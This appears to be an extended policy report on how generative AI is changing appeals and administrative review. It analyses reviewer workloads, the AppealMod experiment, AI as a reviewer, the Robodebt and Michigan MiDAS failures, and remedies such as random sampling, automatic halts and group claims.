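AI could help people with good cases pursue them instead of giving up. The Fair Work Commission's guidance, quoted by Wolters Kluwer (2026), says AI lowers the administrative and emotional barriers that used to make some applicants drop out before filing. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. The same obstacles kept many disability claimants from asking for a reconsideration.

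The little evidence on outcomes is less encouraging. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people looking for help. Inquiries rose only from 415 to 492. That is about 18 inquiries per 100 complaints in 2024, but only about 6 per 100 additional complaints in 2025. AI tools may be sending people to the wrong office, though a shortage of staff could also have held inquiries down. In the German social courts, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved.

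Longer submissions can also increase the hours per review, another term in the formula. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, has received replies of about 200 pages from professional representatives to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. The replies contained multiple inaccuracies, and the representatives can take up to 30% of any award. From a small sample, the service estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments. Some of those responses were clearer because of AI, but others cited laws or past decisions that don't exist, and staff had to check them. If such checking raised the average review from 45 to 90 minutes, the organisation in the example would need 86 reviewers even if requests didn't increase.

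Reviewers can correct more errors even when a large increase in requests consists mostly of weak ones. The correction rate is a_w·r_w, where a_w is the share of wrongly refused people who request review and r_w is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch among those they review. Suppose AI raises the request rate from 20% to 50% among people with wrong decisions, and from 5% to 40% among people with right ones. If 10% of adverse decisions are wrong, requests grow more than sixfold, and the same staff have about seven minutes per case instead of 45. If reviewers used to catch 80% of wrong decisions, the correction rate was 16%. It stays at 16% if they now catch 32%, and rises if they catch more.

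So reviewers could become much worse at their job before the extra requests did more harm than good. A seven-minute review might still be accurate enough when the question is whether a payslip shows a second income, but almost certainly not when a medical history is disputed. The calculation assumes that the organisation accepts shorter reviews. If it keeps reviews at 45 minutes and lets the queue grow, the extra requests make people with good cases wait longer.

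### Staff, fees and settlements

Governments had responded to 56% of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 25% of the cases, made submitting harder in 17%, and redesigned part of the service in 15%.

Hiring shortens waits when there is money for it, as it did for PIP reconsiderations. The Fair Work Commission, by contrast, must cut its budget by about 11% while handling 75% more work than three years earlier, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). It aims to issue 90% of reserved decisions, those a member takes away to write up, within 12 weeks, but had managed only 85% when Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* appeared.

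Fees and short deadlines take effect much faster, which helps explain why the United States has used both for immigration appeals. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. But fees deter people with little money as well as people with weak cases, and in many places governments can't legally charge for welfare applications. Refunding the fee to people who win would help those who are confident of winning, but it would do less for those who expect unfair treatment, as many minority homeowners in Indianapolis seemed to.

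Dutch lawmakers chose a narrower measure for objections to property valuations. They stopped companies from collecting fees on certain types of request they file for owners. This removes one motive for mass filing, and owners can still object themselves.

Organisations can also settle disputes early. In a Fair Work Commission pilot, staff try to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and resolve the dispute informally. The commission says many cases end quickly this way but hasn't published a settlement rate. This saves everyone time but may leave a person with less than a hearing would have given them.

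Settling requests in bulk saves the most time when many have the same cause. Suppose 20,000 of the 80,000 requests in the example come from people whose second income the software ignored. Reviewing them one by one would take 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about 11 reviewers. Finding the fault and recalculating all 20,000 decisions might take a small team a few weeks. But somebody first has to notice that the cases are alike, and reviewers who each handle a few dozen a week may not. Authorities can dismiss requests in bulk just as quickly. German and Japanese authorities have done this with AI-assisted responses to public consultations, but it is harder to defend when each submission concerns one person's income.

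### Adding a step: the AppealMod experiment

One way to reduce requests is to ask people for a little more effort. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run individual communities and can ban users. The experiment ran between April and August 2022 in a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members.

When 880 banned users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of two groups. Appeals from the first group went straight to the moderators, as usual. In the second group, a bot hid each appeal until the user had filled in a form. The form asked users to explain their behaviour, say what they would do differently, describe in their own words the rule they had broken, and pick out which of five sample comments the community should allow. Those who finished it typically took about five minutes.

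| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Share of those that moderators answered | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, while the number of successful appeals fell only from 48 to 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 9% of users who had sent abusive first messages finished the form, compared with 33% of the others. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish. This kind of friction therefore seems to filter out weak cases better than a fee would.

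The experiment was too small to rule out that the form reduced successful appeals by up to about half. Most of those who dropped out, about 260 people, had not been abusive. The researchers didn't record who they were, but mention that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder.

A successful appeal on Reddit also doesn't mean that the ban was a mistake. Moderators mostly looked for users who understood the rules and regretted breaking them. Someone banned in error has nothing to regret, and may find it hard to say which rule they broke or what they would do differently. A lender that copied the idea should ask only for facts the reviewer needs, such as the applicant's current income.

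The form also worked because it took effort, and in 2022 few people had a chatbot that could fill it in for them. An AI tool can now produce in seconds thoughtful answers that would take a person five minutes to write. Schmitz and colleagues expect some forms of friction to weaken as AI improves. That leaves steps AI can't easily do for someone, such as attending an appointment or proving their identity, which tend to be hardest for people who are ill or poor.

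Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has also required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document to disclose this in the document and check the contents, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*. Checking should reduce the number of invented cases, but a person without a lawyer may not be able to identify them.

### AI as the reviewer

An organisation could remove the staffing limit by letting AI review contested decisions, but under most of the laws described earlier, AI review alone would not satisfy a right to human review. AI could still read the file, draft a decision or choose which cases a person sees.

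The documented uses of AI are mostly modest. In the dataset of surges, nearly all the AI tools handled a single step, such as summarising opinion in planning comments or spotting fake medical certificates. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses AI to help staff find the main point of a case faster, but people still make the decisions. The Fair Work Commission is building a tool that checks workplace agreements for missing information before a member decides whether to approve them. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using large language models to give a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. This is closer to a review, but it happens without anyone requesting it.

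None of these organisations appears to have published how often its AI tools are right about contested cases. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Newer models may behave differently, but an AI reviewer with GPT-4o's tendency would be good at noticing a misapplied rule and poor at recognising when a rule produces a harsh result in an unusual case.

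The main danger is that the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewer from another supplier therefore offers less protection than one might expect.

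Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of the first system's errors that it wouldn't make itself, and 10% of those it would. It catches 70% of all the errors if it would make a quarter of them itself, but only 30% if it would make three-quarters. Testing the reviewer on invented mistakes might not reveal this, because they may not be the kind that both systems make. The organisation would have to test it on real errors that people had found in the first system's decisions.

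Human reviewers also make some of the same errors as the first system, especially when they are rushed. A reviewer with 27 seconds can do little more than read the first decision and agree with it, much as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the file. An AI reviewer can read all 200 pages of a submission, in whatever language the person wrote it, and compare the payslip with the figure the software used. It would probably be much better than a rushed human at catching a wrong figure. New information should help an AI reviewer avoid repeating the first system's errors, as it helps people.

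A careful human with 45 minutes can phone the applicant or question whether the rule makes sense, which the AI reviewer might not do. Human reviewers also differ from one another, so if one misses an error, another may catch it in the next person's case, and the organisation may then notice the pattern. A single model is likely to give the same wrong answer to everyone in the same position. Because every appeal goes to the same model, AI tools that write appeals could also learn which phrases persuade it.

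One compromise is to let AI grant requests but leave every rejection to a person. This protects applicants from a second automated refusal but saves little work. If AI granted 30% of the 8 million requests in the example, the 43 reviewers would still have 5.6 million to decide, with 39 seconds for each request.

Alternatively, AI could read everything and pass only the doubtful refusals to people. If it passed on 5%, or 400,000 cases, the 43 reviewers would have about nine minutes for each. The other 7.6 million people who asked for a review would have a refusal that no human had reconsidered, so the organisation could not honestly call the process human review. It could at least estimate how many of those refusals were wrong by checking a random 2,000 of them. At 45 minutes each, this would take about one extra reviewer. If 40 turned out to be wrong, the estimate would be about 150,000 people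 wrongly refused.

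## Errors that nobody appeals

Review on request, whether by a human or an AI, is a weak defence against a *systematic error*, one fault in a rule, dataset or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Most of the people affected don't object, and a reviewer can help the few who do without fixing the fault. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against about half a million benefit recipients without a legal basis.

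### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on income support reported their earnings each fortnight, and higher earnings generally meant a lower benefit. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to compare those reports with tax records. The tax records gave a total for the year, so the software spread it evenly over every fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If the average was higher than the amount a person had reported, the department asked for evidence that the report was right. If the person didn't provide it, the department demanded money back.

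Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The software spread her income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden $13,000. To clear herself, she might have needed payslips from years earlier, because the scheme went back as far as 2010–11.

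Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly vary. The law professor Terry Carney said in an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the government's own data showed this was true of just 7% of recipients.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and that the government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, put the number of people at about 433,000. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaged income couldn't show who or by how much.

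### How few debts reached the tribunal

Nobody knows how many people asked the department for an internal review. The department didn't label Robodebt cases, so staff later had to search files by hand even to find the ones that had reached the tribunal. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, still publishes no figures on internal reviews, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*.

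Carney calculates that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the external reviewer, dealt with about one debt in 2,000. Before reaching the tribunal, people had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the law didn't require. The department also delayed or refused to make the formal decision a person needed in order to appeal.

The figures available at the time were easy to misread in both directions. By March 2018 the tribunal had decided 416 appeals against robo-debts and left 64% of the debts unchanged, according to official figures in the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). That made most of the debts look sound. The department replied that the debts set aside were less than 0.1% of completed reviews that had found a debt, SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports. That made nearly all of them look sound. Yet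 no debt that relied on averaging had a legal basis, whether or not anyone appealed. (Some of the 416 may have relied on payslips instead.)

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Carney was also a member of the tribunal, and in March 2017 he ruled that income averaging was unlawful. He did so in four more cases that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal principles that might have ruled it out.

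The department didn't appeal the rulings against it, nor did it follow their reasoning in other cases. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the rulings public, and Carney believes that is why the department didn't appeal.

The average debt was about $2,200, so quietly giving up all 431 would have cost the government only roughly $1 million, while a public ruling put the whole $1.75 billion at risk.

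Neglect may also have played a part. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission she hadn't read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, which was probably feasible, but the branch evidently had no reliable way of getting the important ones to the people who could stop the scheme.

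An outside investigation also failed. In January 2017, after heavy press criticism, the department paused the scheme to fix problems with how it worked, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who did not learn the full background to 2014 legal advice that averaging might be unlawful.

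### How Robodebt ended

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The government cancelled the first recipient's debt just before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also cancelled the second's, but wouldn't pay interest on the money it had already taken, so that case continued. In November the court declared the debt unlawful.

The government then stopped raising debts based only on averages. In 2020 it said it would cancel the existing ones and refund what people had paid. The court case may not have been the only reason, because the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had advised in September 2019 that averaging was unlawful. But by then the tribunal had been reaching similar conclusions for more than two years.

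### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency let a fraud-detection system called MiDAS accuse people without a human checking the case. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state re-examined some of them, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

The state then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases from the same period. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for all 28,000, about 13,000 people were wrongly accused in addition to the 20,000 or more already identified. Bridge Michigan puts the total at 40,000.

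*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appealed fraud accusations were upheld. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so some could not appeal in time. There appears to be no published figure for the share of accusations that people contested.

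The 92% reversal rate on appeal happened to match the error rate in the first group of cases, but it was nearly double the rate in the second. Only the re-examination could show how the rates compared. Still, such a high reversal rate was reason enough to stop the system and investigate.

### From one reversal to a general correction

A reversal helps other people only if someone has to count it alongside similar ones, publish the pattern and act on the cause. In Robodebt, the department didn't label the cases, the tribunal didn't publish its rulings, and nobody had to change the software after a reversal.

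Australia has since set up a new tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve significant points of law or policy. Its president can refer a systemic problem to the responsible department, which then has three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, what it has done in response.

The first referral, in December 2024, concerned *income apportionment*, an older method that assigned earnings to the wrong fortnights. The council decided not to hold an inquiry, but the department had already stopped recovering the affected debts after a tribunal ruling. Carney calls the new powers a considerable advance, but points out that they depend on cases reaching the tribunal and that nothing guarantees a remedy.

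Publicity doesn't necessarily lead to more appeals. In roughly the first year after the apportionment problem became public, only 531 people lodged a formal appeal, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Reviews of historical debts*. Finding and fixing systematic errors therefore also requires checks that nobody has to request.

### Checking a random sample

The cheapest such check is to pick uncontested decisions at random and examine them properly. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong and the organisation checks *n* of them, the estimate will usually (95% of the time) be within this margin of the truth:

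margin ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 10% of a random sample of 1,000 cases are wrong, the margin of error is 2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about two percentage points either way. The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 cases are as informative about 10 million refusals as about 100,000. At 45 minutes a case, one reviewer would need about half a year to check them. Sampling is the only form of human checking whose workload doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions.

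Other questions need much larger samples:

| What the organisation wants to know | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| The overall error rate, if about 10%, to within two points | 1,000 |
| The same rate to within one point | About 3,500 |
| Whether one group has a 13% error rate and another 10% | About 1,800 from each group |
| Whether a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 exists | About 30,000 |

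The third row gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If a group makes up 5% of the people refused, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be more than eight percentage points. The organisation should therefore sample small groups separately.

The sample in the last row has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, which the checker must then recognise. In 10 million refusals, such a fault would harm 1,000 people. Finding it through a complaint from one of them takes much less work, so sampling can't replace review on request.

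Checking a small sample of debts would have exposed Robodebt if the checkers had compared the averaged incomes with real payslips. Checkers who only asked whether staff had followed the department's procedure would have passed nearly every debt, because the procedure was to average incomes. Checkers also need a reason to find mistakes, and the lawyers who checked American veterans' appeals apparently had none.

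Checking a sample also doesn't give anyone a hearing. Suppose 720,000 people don't appeal their refusals and 10% of those refusals are wrong. Checking a sample of 1,000 will correct about 100 of them. The other 71,900 or so people who were wrongly refused will still have the wrong decision until the organisation looks for them.

### Re-examining past decisions

In *own-initiative review*, an organisation or regulator looks for errors that nobody has appealed by re-examining decisions without waiting for requests. DWP, the British benefits department, did this with PIP claims after a Supreme Court judgment known as MM.

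The July 2019 judgment concerned people who need help to deal with others face to face. It widened the kinds of help that count as "social support", which earns more points in the assessment than "prompting". The extra points could raise a person's award or qualify them for one.

DWP began re-examining old claims in September 2021 and finished in November 2025. The table compares this with a smaller exercise that followed the LB tribunal decision on help with managing treatment. The figures come from the minister's statement to Parliament (Timms, 2026).

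| | MM | LB |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | September 2021 to November 2025 | October 2019 to January 2024 |
| Cases reviewed | 350,000 | 44,000 |
| Back payments | 48,000 | Fewer than 100 |
| Total paid | £270 million | £188,000 |
| Cases reviewed per payment | About 7 | More than 440 |

The MM payments averaged about £5,600. DWP doesn't appear to have published what the reviews cost. If each review took 45 minutes and a reviewer costs £60,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, the MM exercise would have cost about £11 million and paid out 24 times as much. The LB exercise would have cost £1.4 million and paid out £188,000.

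DWP could have discovered the difference in advance by checking a random sample. For every 1,000 cases, it would have found about 137 people to pay in the MM group and about two in the LB group. It could then have looked for a narrower set of LB claims to review, although that would have risked missing some of the few people who were owed money.

DWP also wrote to around 275,000 people who were less likely to benefit from the MM judgment, inviting them to ask for a review. About 4,800 (1.7%) did, according to *PIP administrative exercise for MM*. Relatively few of the rest were probably owed anything. About 220 payments appear to have gone to the 275,000, including terminally ill and recently deceased people whose claims DWP reviewed without a request. But if a known mistake affects a larger share of people, an invitation that 98% don't take up is a poor way to correct it.

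The bulk reviews also produced mistakes. DWP changed about 390 of the MM decisions after claimants asked for a reconsideration, and paid them £2.8 million. So people still need a way to contest the result when an organisation re-examines their cases on its own initiative.

The main weakness of own-initiative review is that somebody must first discover the fault. The MM exercise began more than five years after a tribunal adopted the wider reading of "social support" in one claimant's case. Staff at Services Australia noticed a mistake in automatic deductions that left nearly 44,000 people owed refunds, some dating back to 2007. About 2,700 of them had died before anyone identified the problem, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*.

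A regulator could search for such faults routinely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies release their algorithms and business rules for independent experts to examine. An auditor who could see the averaging rule would not have had to rely on what officials told the Ombudsman.

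### Halting the system automatically

An organisation could also commit in advance to stop a system when reversals pass a threshold. For example, it might suspend a type of debt once the tribunal has reviewed at least 100 decisions about it and changed at least a third of them. In the three years to mid-2023, the tribunal changed about a quarter of the Australian social security decisions it received, so a third would be unusual. By March 2018 it had changed 36% of the 416 robo-debts it had decided, so this rule would have stopped Robodebt at least 20 months before the court did. In Michigan, where people won 92% of appeals, almost any threshold would have stopped the system.

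The minimum number of cases prevents most false alarms. If a quarter of decisions normally change, there is about a 22% chance that at least four of the first ten will change by luck alone, but only about a 3% chance that at least 34 of the first 100 will. The 3% figure rises if the organisation checks the figures every week.

Halting an entire benefits system would also delay correct decisions and hurt people waiting for money, so it makes more sense to suspend only the harmful part, such as debt collection or account closures, and let approvals continue. The rule should also set conditions for restarting the system. Robodebt, for example, resumed after its 2017 pause still using income averaging.

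Triggers based on reversals miss faults that few people appeal. An organisation can also avoid setting off a trigger by conceding strong cases before a ruling, unless concessions count too. Triggers can also come years late. The share of decisions the tribunal changed rose from 26% to 49% in 2023–24, partly because of income apportionment, a method the agency had stopped using in December 2020. A rule that reacts only to a rise in reversals would also miss a system that was bad from its first day, since there would be no better period to compare it with.

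None of the laws described at the start of this report sets a numerical trigger. Australian officials have halted automated decisions voluntarily since Robodebt. For example, they paused some automatic cancellations of unemployment benefits after realising that these didn't comply with the law. Carney notes that they acted very late and that the tribunal had not detected the problem.

### Group claims

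In a group claim, or class action, one court case covers many people with the same complaint. This makes it harder for an organisation to end the case by settling with one person, as the Australian government did with its first Robodebt challenger.

The first settlement for Robodebt's victims, in 2021, was worth $112 million. Lawyers reopened it after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved another $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The compensation averages about $3,800 per claimant.

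Even here, only about a quarter of those who received a debt, 125,000 people, came forward, although that is a far higher share than ever reached the tribunal. The government's 2020 decision to cancel and refund the debts, by contrast, did not depend on individual claims.

Group claims are also slow. The further compensation came more than six years after the court declared averaging unlawful, and people accused by MiDAS waited until 2022 for a payout. Lawyers need a fault that affects everyone in much the same way and enough money at stake to justify years of work. It is harder to bring a group claim over a model that weighs hundreds of factors differently for each applicant than over a rule that divides income by 26.

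A court can intervene only when the law has been broken, and a system can be inaccurate without being illegal. Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the old rules. A random sample could have revealed its errors, but someone with authority over the scheme would still have had to act on the result.
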